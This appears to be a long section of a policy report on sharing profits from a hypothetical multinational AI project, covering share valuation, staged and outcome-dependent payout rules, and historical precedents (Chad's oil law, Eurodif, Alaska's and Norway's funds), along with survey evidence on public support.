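AI share prices respond more directly to news about AI, but Chow and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on them. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone. A government might seize the winning company, or the company might have promised its profits to others. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. The most successful developer might also be a private company whose shares the public cannot buy.

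Even a sharp fall in AI share prices could reflect a very small change in beliefs about a windfall. In the first estimate, the example project would lose a quarter of its value if the probability of a windfall fell from 5 percent to about 3.7 percent and the probability of failure rose by the same amount. It would lose just as much if investors kept the same probabilities but became less confident of being paid. Anyone who used the stock market to set C's price after such a fall would charge C much less than before, without knowing which belief had changed.

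Companies' spending is another sign of what they expect. The five largest American technology firms spent 380 billion dollars on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the paper's model, AI would have to add between 5 and 58 percentage points to the economy's total growth by 2030 to justify the spending. Safe interest rates would rise by only about half a point, which is further reason to doubt that bonds would reveal a coming boom. The spending shows that company leaders are serious, but they may also be spending because they fear falling behind.

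Forecasters have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Forecasters expected 60 percent on a test of simple computer use, but the best score was 72.6 percent. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

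Both misses were underestimates, but that is only a weak reason to be wary of a very low probability for the windfall. A high test score is still far from a profit of 3 trillion dollars, and companies can lose money while their models improve. C's ministry would do better to calculate the share's value at several probabilities and look for terms that are acceptable at all of them.

### Selling the shares in stages

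Selling the shares at different times avoids relying on a single price. Forethought would sell part of its proposed project this way, mainly so that each sale could pay for a larger training run. Later buyers would also know more about whether the technology works.

Suppose the members of the example project plan to test a model after two years and think it has an even chance of performing well. If it does, they would put the chances of failure, ordinary success and a windfall at 30, 60 and 10 percent. If it performs badly, they would put them at 90, 10 and 0 percent. The two sets average to the 60, 35 and 5 percent that the members started with.

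| Price of a tenth of the project, billions of dollars | Before the test | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall money worth as much as today's, and always paid | 160.5 | 318 | 3 |
| Windfall money worth a tenth as much, and paid half the time | 18 | 33 | 3 |

If the test result were bad, everyone would agree on a price of 3 billion dollars, but after a good result buyers' valuations would still differ by almost a factor of ten. The test shows whether the AI works, but not what money will be worth in a transformed economy or whether the project will keep its promises. If members traded shares at book value, as Intelsat's did, the result wouldn't affect the price, because the chips and buildings would have cost the same either way.

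Paying in stages suits a cautious member. If C paid 10 billion dollars at the start and could decide after the test whether to pay another 10 billion, it would save the second payment whenever the result was bad. But the project needs money to reach the test, and it wouldn't get any if every member waited for the result. Members that invest before the test should therefore get a lower price for their shares.

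A right to buy later at a fixed price is valuable too. On the more cautious assumptions, if the treaty let C buy a tenth of the project for $18 billion after the test, C would have a 50% chance of gaining $15 billion and could decline to buy otherwise. Before the test, the right would be worth about $7.5 billion. A and B should recognise it as a gift, though they might choose to give it to help a smaller country join.

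### Terms with a review date

The members could also agree on temporary shares and set a date for renegotiating them, as Intelsat's founders did. In Forethought's draft treaty, the deadline for permanent terms depends partly on when AGI arrives, and a committee of experts decides that date if it is disputed. Whoever appoints the committee would have a lot of influence over the money. A member that liked its temporary share would want experts who define AGI very strictly, because that could delay the deadline. If the example project began earning its windfall when AGI arrived and the shares were renegotiated five years later, it would earn 15 trillion dollars under the temporary terms, and each percentage point would be worth 150 billion dollars.

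A trigger based on profit would be harder to dispute. The treaty could require a review within a year of the project's first 100-billion-dollar profit, or on a fixed date if that came sooner. Managers could still delay the review by building up reserves, so auditors would need to count money added to reserves as profit for this purpose.

The fallback if the review fails matters as much as the review's timing. If the temporary shares continue, the member that gains most from them can keep them by refusing every proposal. The treaty could instead send half of each year's profit to an independent account until the members agree. In a windfall year, that would withhold 1.5 trillion dollars and give every member a strong reason to settle. A would be under less pressure if it hosted the project's suppliers, because it would still collect tax from them while B and C waited.

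### Shares that change with the outcome

A treaty can also set different percentages for different levels of profit from the start. This is especially useful when members disagree about the probability of a windfall. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a windfall and a 35 percent chance of ordinary success, while C thinks the chances are 1 percent and 39 percent. C can give up part of its share of a windfall it thinks unlikely in return for a larger share of ordinary profit.

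Under one such rule, A, B and C would receive 40, 30 and 30 percent of the first 300 billion dollars the project ever distributed, and 52, 30 and 18 percent of everything after that.

| Billions of dollars over ten years | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success, by investment share | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Ordinary success, new rule | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Windfall, by investment share | 15,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
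| Windfall, new rule | 15,564 | 9,000 | 5,436 |

C's expected return rises from 83 to 89 billion dollars by C's estimate, and A's rises from 803 to 820 billion by A's estimate. Both members gain because they disagree about the probability.

A would still have reasons to object. The calculation counts a windfall dollar as equal to an ordinary one. If A valued a windfall dollar at only a tenth of an ordinary one, its expected return would fall from 128 to 120 billion dollars, and it would reject the rule. In the ordinary outcome, A would also object to receiving only 12 billion dollars a year after supplying half the capital. It could earn 15 billion a year alone in the earlier bargaining example, so it would gain by leaving. The rule would work only if the treaty made leaving expensive, or if A's advantage over the others had shrunk by then.

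If C complained, it would be after a windfall, when its government would have to explain why it had given away 564 billion dollars. The government could point out that C still received more than 5 trillion, but a new government might demand the original fifth. B's payments don't change, so B has no obvious reason to object, but if it is as sceptical as C, it may ask for the same exchange. A would then have to give up even more of the ordinary profit.

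The rule uses the total distributed since the start because a yearly threshold, like the brackets of a windfall clause, would reward shifting profit between years. If the higher rates for C applied to the first 30 billion dollars of each year's profit, C would receive 18 billion from two years of 30 billion each, but only 14.4 billion if the project reported 60 billion in one year and nothing in the next. A would gain the difference and has the most influence over when the project reports its profits.

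### Guarantees, outside valuers and payment in services

A minimum payment would deal more directly with C's fear of losing everything. Because a failed project has no profit, another member would have to fund the payment. Suppose A promises to pay C 10 billion dollars if the project fails. Both think failure is 60 percent likely, so the promise costs A 6 billion on average. In return, C gives A one percentage point of any windfall, which would be worth 300 billion dollars. C values that point at 3 billion and A values it at 15 billion, so each thinks it has gained. A's legislature would probably dislike this, because if the project failed, A would lose its own 50 billion and owe C another 10 billion.

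When a member wants to leave or buy more shares, the treaty could let an independent valuer set the price. The valuer can check the project's contracts, running costs and chips, but has no special knowledge of whether a windfall is 1 or 5 percent likely. It should therefore publish the probability, payoff and value of money it assumed for each outcome, so that members can see where they disagree. The treaty could also make the buyer and seller each name a price and require the valuer to choose one. A seller that asked for $321 billion for C's share when most experts thought it was worth $50 billion would probably lose, so both sides would have a reason to name a moderate price.

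A stock market could supply the price instead. Bostrom suggests that an AI company could remain private while a publicly traded fund owned a large part of it. If the fund held 5 percent of the example project and investors valued the fund at 20 billion dollars, the whole project would be worth about 400 billion. The members could average the price over several months to reduce the effect of sudden falls. Bostrom warns that a public listing can force a company to reveal information useful to its competitors, and a fund would need to publish enough about the project for investors to judge it. The price would also reflect what money was worth to those investors, who might be much richer after a windfall than C's citizens.

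Members can avoid some of these estimates by contributing services or products, which Forethought's draft treaty allows alongside money. This would suit C, which makes equipment for chip factories, but A and B would need to check the equipment's price. If C supplied equipment that listed for $20 billion but cost $12 billion to make, it would get its fifth of the project while risking much less than it appeared to.

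C could also take its return as a fifth of the project's computing capacity. In the ordinary year, when customers pay 75 billion dollars for the whole capacity, C's share would be worth 15 billion. C would have to pay a fifth of the 45 billion that goes to running costs, reserves and capital repayment, leaving it with 6 billion, the same as its dividend would have been. After a windfall, C's hospitals and companies could use the AI directly, even if money had lost most of its value. But C could hardly use a fifth of such a large system, so it would need the right to resell what it didn't use, and the other members would want a say in who could buy it.

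## Whether promises to share windfalls have been kept

Most of the rules described so far have never been applied to a windfall, but Chad, Alaska and Norway made rules for oil money and then received a great deal of it. Chad's government rewrote its rule about two years after the first exports. Alaska has kept its savings but cut the payments to residents, and Norway has largely followed its rule. The Eurodif uranium plant resembles a joint AI project more closely than the oil cases do, because several states paid for it and one of them controlled the technology, but it never earned a windfall. Iran, one of the investors, spent more than a decade trying to get its money back.

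### How a bargain becomes obsolete

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company builds a mine, the government has to offer it good terms, because the mine may fail and the company can still invest elsewhere. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it and everyone can see the profit. The government can then demand more, and the company will usually give in as long as staying is more profitable than leaving.

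Members of a joint AI project could face the same problem. Suppose A hosts the example project's data centres and holds the model. B and C have spent 50 billion dollars, and if they left, they would recover only what their half of the used chips sold for, perhaps 10 billion. In a windfall year, A could cut B and C's combined dividend from 1,500 billion dollars to 100 billion, and they would still do better by staying.

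How much A could take depends partly on how much each side loses by waiting. Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, apply Vernon's theory to the World Bank's dealings with Chad, drawing on a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In the model, two sides take turns proposing how to split a prize, which loses value for them with each round of delay. If it loses 10 percent of its value per round for both sides, whoever makes the first offer gets about 53 percent. If A makes the first offer and the prize loses 5 percent per round for A but 20 percent for its partners, A gets about 83 percent. A host that keeps collecting revenue during a dispute has this advantage.

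### Chad's oil law

Chad was one of the world's poorest countries when oil companies planned to pipe its oil through Cameroon to the coast. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) reports that Exxon would not proceed without the World Bank. The Bank wanted the money to reduce poverty, so Chad's parliament passed a law in 1999 that divided the state's royalties and dividends in advance. Of every 100 dollars in royalties, 10 went to a fund for future generations, 72 to priorities such as health, schools and roads, and 4.50 to the region that produced the oil. The government could spend the remaining 13.50 as it liked. The oil companies paid the money into a London account that the Bank could freeze.

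The planners of the Chad-Cameroon oil project had assumed an oil price of about 15 dollars a barrel. The price averaged 65 dollars from 2004 to 2007, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). Chad received almost 4.4 billion dollars from oil between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the forecast.

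By late 2005 rebels were threatening President Idriss Déby's government, war in neighbouring Darfur was spreading across the border, and civil servants were on strike over unpaid salaries. In December parliament abolished the fund for future generations, made security a priority sector, and roughly doubled the share of oil revenue that the government could spend freely, to 30 percent. The government used the fund's $36 million to reduce its deficit.

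The World Bank suspended 124 million dollars in loans and froze the London account, which held 125 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. In April 2006 Chad's oil minister threatened to stop the flow of oil within three days. Later that month the Bank reached an interim agreement that accepted the 30 percent share and released the frozen money in three monthly installments. Gould and Winters attribute the retreat largely to pressure from France and the United States, which had interests in Chad's stability and oil.

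A permanent agreement followed in July. Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its entire budget on the priority sectors, which on paper was more than the old law required. In 2007 it spent about 58 percent. The Bank then asked Chad to repay its loans early. Chad did so in September 2008, and the arrangement ended. Chad's military spending rose from about 14 million dollars in 2000 to about 315 million by 2009.

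The law had some effect while it lasted. By December 2005 Chad had earned almost 400 million dollars in direct oil revenue, and 256 million of it had gone to poverty-reduction projects. The Bank's evaluators think Chad would probably have spent less on such projects without the programme, though they found much waste. They blame the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, while the government blames the fighting. The fighting was real, and a member of a future AI treaty could make a similar excuse. The treaty could let a member in an emergency borrow from money reserved for others, up to a fixed limit and with a repayment date, so that a war did not become a reason to abolish the whole rule.

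### Iran's stake in Eurodif

France and several partners founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. The plant was in France, and only France had access to the technology. Iran held its stake through a French-Iranian company called Sofidif. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 American report that put Sofidif's share of Eurodif at 25 percent and Iran's share of Sofidif at 40 percent, so Iran indirectly owned 10 percent of Eurodif.

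Iran also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new leaders cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, as Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* recounts. Iran wanted its loan back with interest, but France replied that Iran owed compensation for the orders it had cancelled.

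Eurodif persuaded a French court to freeze the loan repayments. According to vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, the Paris Court of Appeal lifted the freeze in April 1982 because the money, once repaid, would be public funds of a foreign state, but France's highest court later sided with Eurodif. MEES's *Financial and Banking News* reported that France eventually repaid 330 million dollars of the loan under an arbitration agreement that Iran's parliament ratified in May 1987.

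By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again. Its foreign minister came to Paris that July to complete a settlement, but Iran's last-minute request for enriched uranium stopped the signing, according to French press reports cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France argued that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. The two countries settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received 1.6 billion dollars in total for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had almost tripled since 1974, so this bought less than two-thirds of what the original billion-dollar loan would have bought then.

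Iran remained a shareholder with very few rights. In April 2007, a French foreign ministry spokesman said in a briefing reproduced by Akhbar Boom that the 1991 settlement gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take uranium. Iran could still receive dividends through Sofidif, but France was blocking them because a United Nations resolution had ordered states to freeze the assets of Iran's atomic energy agency.

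Iran shares the blame, since it cancelled the contract first. Eurodif supplied its other partners and went on to sell fuel to almost 100 reactors, so a host that controls the technology does not necessarily cheat everyone. But Iran's 10 percent share gave it no practical way to obtain fuel once its relations with France collapsed. Iranian officials later cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home. An AI project that stopped serving a member could likewise push that member into building a rival system. The treaty should at least specify what happens to the dividends of a member under sanctions, for example that they go into an interest-bearing account.

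### Alaska's savings and its dividend

Alaska made two promises about its oil money and protected them differently. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of mineral royalties and related income into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. An ordinary law governs the yearly dividend to residents, which began in 1982. That law sets the payout at 10.5 percent of the fund's net income over the previous five years.

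In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use part of the Permanent Fund's investment earnings to balance the state budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. About 83 percent said no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians left the dividend formula alone for another 17 years.

Oil prices collapsed after 2014, leaving Alaska with a deficit of more than $3 billion. The state had no income tax or general sales tax to make up the difference. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year and that the governor can veto it, whatever the formula requires.

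| Year | Dividend per resident, dollars |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,072 |
| 2016 | 1,022 |
| 2018 | 1,600 |
| 2020 | 992 |
| 2022 | 3,284 |
| 2025 | 1,000 |

In 2018 Alaska's legislature limited how much the state could take from the Permanent Fund each year to about 5 percent of the fund's average value. It did not set how much of that would go to dividends, so politicians now negotiate the amount every year. The 2022 payment was the largest ever because high oil prices had filled the budget, and it included extra money for energy bills. The old dividend formula is still law, but the state has not followed it since 2015.

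The fund itself was worth more than 80 billion dollars in 2025, so the constitutional promise has held. Cutting the dividend was a choice about who should bear the deficit. A family of four lost about 4,000 dollars in 2016 regardless of income, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the rich. An AI treaty should protect the payments to recipients as firmly as the fund, since a government can keep the savings intact and still stop sharing the income.

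### Norway's spending rule

Norway established its oil fund, which invests only abroad, in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. By law, the state's net revenue from oil and gas goes into the fund, and parliament can take money out only through the national budget. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

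The guideline is not part of the constitution, and it lets governments spend more in a recession, as they did during the pandemic in 2020. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, and the state's net petroleum revenue rose to almost 1,300 billion kroner, from about 290 billion in 2021. Norway put the money in the fund and kept its spending below 3 percent.

Norwegians have several reasons to keep the rule as it is. They were already fairly rich when the oil money arrived, the main parties support saving, and the rule still gives them a large income. According to Zuckerman, the fund now has well over 2 trillion dollars, so 3 percent of it is more than 60 billion dollars a year. Chad's government, by contrast, was asking people to save for future generations while it could not pay its soldiers.

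Norway's promise was also to its own citizens. Poland's prime minister argued in 2022 that Norway should share its extra gas profits with Ukraine. In early 2023 Norway promised Ukraine 75 billion kroner over five years, less than 6 percent of its petroleum revenue for 2022 alone, though it later raised the total to more than 200 billion. This was generous by the standards of foreign aid, but Norway chose the amount freely. The saving rule gave foreigners no claim, so its success is weak evidence of whether a rich state would keep a promise to pay them.

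### Which safeguards had an effect

Holding money abroad gave the World Bank some power over Chad, but only over money that had already reached the account. Chad could still stop the flow of oil, and at its request the oil companies suspended their payments into the account for a time. One person told the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". In the Eurodif dispute, money held abroad protected France, which was holding what Iran wanted back. As in Chad, the members of an AI project could divert customers' payments from the outside account suggested for the windfall clause, but frequent payments would limit how much they could withhold. In a windfall year B and C are due 125 billion dollars a month, so under a monthly schedule A could withhold only that much before they noticed.

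Lenders are supposed to restrain a government because it will want to borrow again. *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains that the strongest version of this strategy includes the World Bank, and treats Chad as an important test. The threat of losing future loans weakened as Chad's oil revenue grew. Chad ended its arrangement with the World Bank in 2008 by repaying 65.7 million dollars, about two weeks of that year's oil revenue. According to the International Crisis Group, Chad also began arbitration against its European lender, which then accepted early repayment too. *Betting on oil* concludes that outside donors are unlikely to overcome the obsolescing bargain in undemocratic states.

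The oversight committee for Chad's oil revenue had nine members, four of them from outside the government. President Idriss Déby gained influence over the other five by putting a brother-in-law in charge of the central bank, choosing a new head of the supreme court and controlling parliament's appointments. The committee still published a critical report in 2004, but it could not compel the government to act. A similar body for an AI treaty would need direct control over payments and members chosen by the countries that are owed money.

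Constitutional protection worked in Alaska because the state has independent courts and voters must approve any amendment. It would have helped much less in Chad, where Déby changed the constitution in 2005 to stay in power. The Alaskan dividend also gave hundreds of thousands of people a reason to object to cuts, which helps explain why the state has never stopped paying it. The poor in Chad received no cheque and might not have known how much they had lost. Direct payments would therefore give an AI treaty more defenders, but most people who would defend payments to non-members could not vote in the countries that pay.

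The design of Chad's rule also made it easier to attack. It applied the same percentages whether revenue was small or large, although the state could not spend the larger sums well. The evaluators suggest that flexible targets with progressively stronger reviews might have worked better, but doubt that any design could have succeeded without the government's support. Even the terms of a written contract can be changed when the money is large, as when OpenAI's investors and managers removed its caps on returns.

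In March 2023, after the Bank had left, Chad's government nationalised Savannah Energy's 40 percent stake in the same oilfields, the Journal of Petroleum Technology reported. Savannah, which had bought the stake from ExxonMobil, called this a breach of its agreements and said it would go to arbitration.

### What surveys reveal about public support

A government might hesitate to break a promise to share an AI windfall if voters strongly supported sharing it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which received wide coverage in July 2026, found that most Americans supported a bill requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The survey questioned 1,690 American adults online on 18 and 19 June. A randomly chosen half were told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill, and the rest were told only that "a Senator" had.

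| Sponsor in the question | People asked | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a Senator" | 849 | 21% | 48% | 69% |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | 841 | 24% | 40% | 64% |

The margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample and about 4 points for each half, so the five-point difference may be due to chance. Even with Sanders's name attached, 48 percent of Republicans backed the bill, according to Verasight (2026).

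The headline figure probably overstates how many people had a firm opinion. The published results for this question list only four answers, from strong support to strong opposition. Other questions in the same survey let people say they were unsure or did not know enough, and 33 to 56 percent did. Most supporters also chose "somewhat" rather than strong support. The question did not mention any drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) notes objections about property rights and reduced investment, and people who heard these might answer differently.

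They might also expect more money than the fund could easily provide. Sanders's bill would pay out 5 percent of the fund a year, which could give each American more than $1,000, according to Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. But Fortune (2026) noted that many of the most valuable AI companies were not profitable. A fund that owned their shares would receive few dividends and would have to sell shares to make the payments.

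The poll also asked only about sharing with other Americans. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries, and a further 8,000 in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, about their support for sharing across borders. They described to the smaller group a worldwide limit on carbon emissions, under which companies would buy permits and the revenue would give every adult in the world about 30 dollars a month. They told Americans that the scheme would cost the typical American 85 dollars a month. 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans still supported it.

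Fabre and his colleagues checked whether people were only trying to sound generous. In one test, they gave people lists of policies and asked how many they supported, without asking which. Some lists included the climate scheme, which let the researchers work out how many people supported it without asking anyone directly. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a real petition, and people choosing between imaginary political platforms were more likely to prefer one that included the scheme.

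This is much better evidence than a single poll question, and it suggests that a government could propose payments abroad without necessarily losing voters' support. But it concerns a climate policy, which people may see as payment for damage that rich countries caused. Voters might be more generous with an AI windfall because sharing it would not raise their household bills, or less generous because they thought their own country had earned it. Surveys cannot measure how people would react once the money had arrived and their own hospitals needed it. Alaskans opposed the use of their fund's earnings by five to one, but their government still halved the dividend when it ran short of money.

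### When the host also controls the technology

An AI host could be in a stronger position than Chad was. Chad needed foreign companies to pump its oil and needed Cameroon to let the oil through to the sea, although Chinese companies were ready to replace the existing investors. If A hosted the example project and employed its engineers, it could run the system without B or C. It could also copy the model to other computers in a few hours.

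A would gain by breaking the treaty if it lost less profit as a result than it owed. B and C are due half of the profit, so to deter A, customers, suppliers and other governments would have to be able to destroy more than half of that profit. If A owed only 10 percent, to non-members, retaliation that destroyed slightly more than a tenth would be enough. A modest share for outsiders is therefore easier to enforce than a large one, provided some powerful country is willing to retaliate for them.

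AI chips age quickly, which helps the partners. A would soon need new ones, and C could refuse to supply its equipment for chip factories. In the ordinary year, A might also need its partners' money for the next generation of chips. It would not need their money in a windfall year, but replacing C's equipment could still take several years. C's best protection might be to keep its chip-equipment industry at home and sell the project only the equipment it needs for the next year or two.

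Eurodif's rival Urenco was set up differently. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom based it on an international agreement, whereas French law alone governed Eurodif. Arms Control Today notes that this avoided the unequal status of Eurodif's partners. An AI project could similarly keep working copies of the model and enough computing power in several member countries. If B and C could earn 600 billion dollars a year from their own copies after a break with A, they would have no reason to accept less than that from A. The members would have a better chance of being paid, but they would have to accept a greater risk that the model is stolen.
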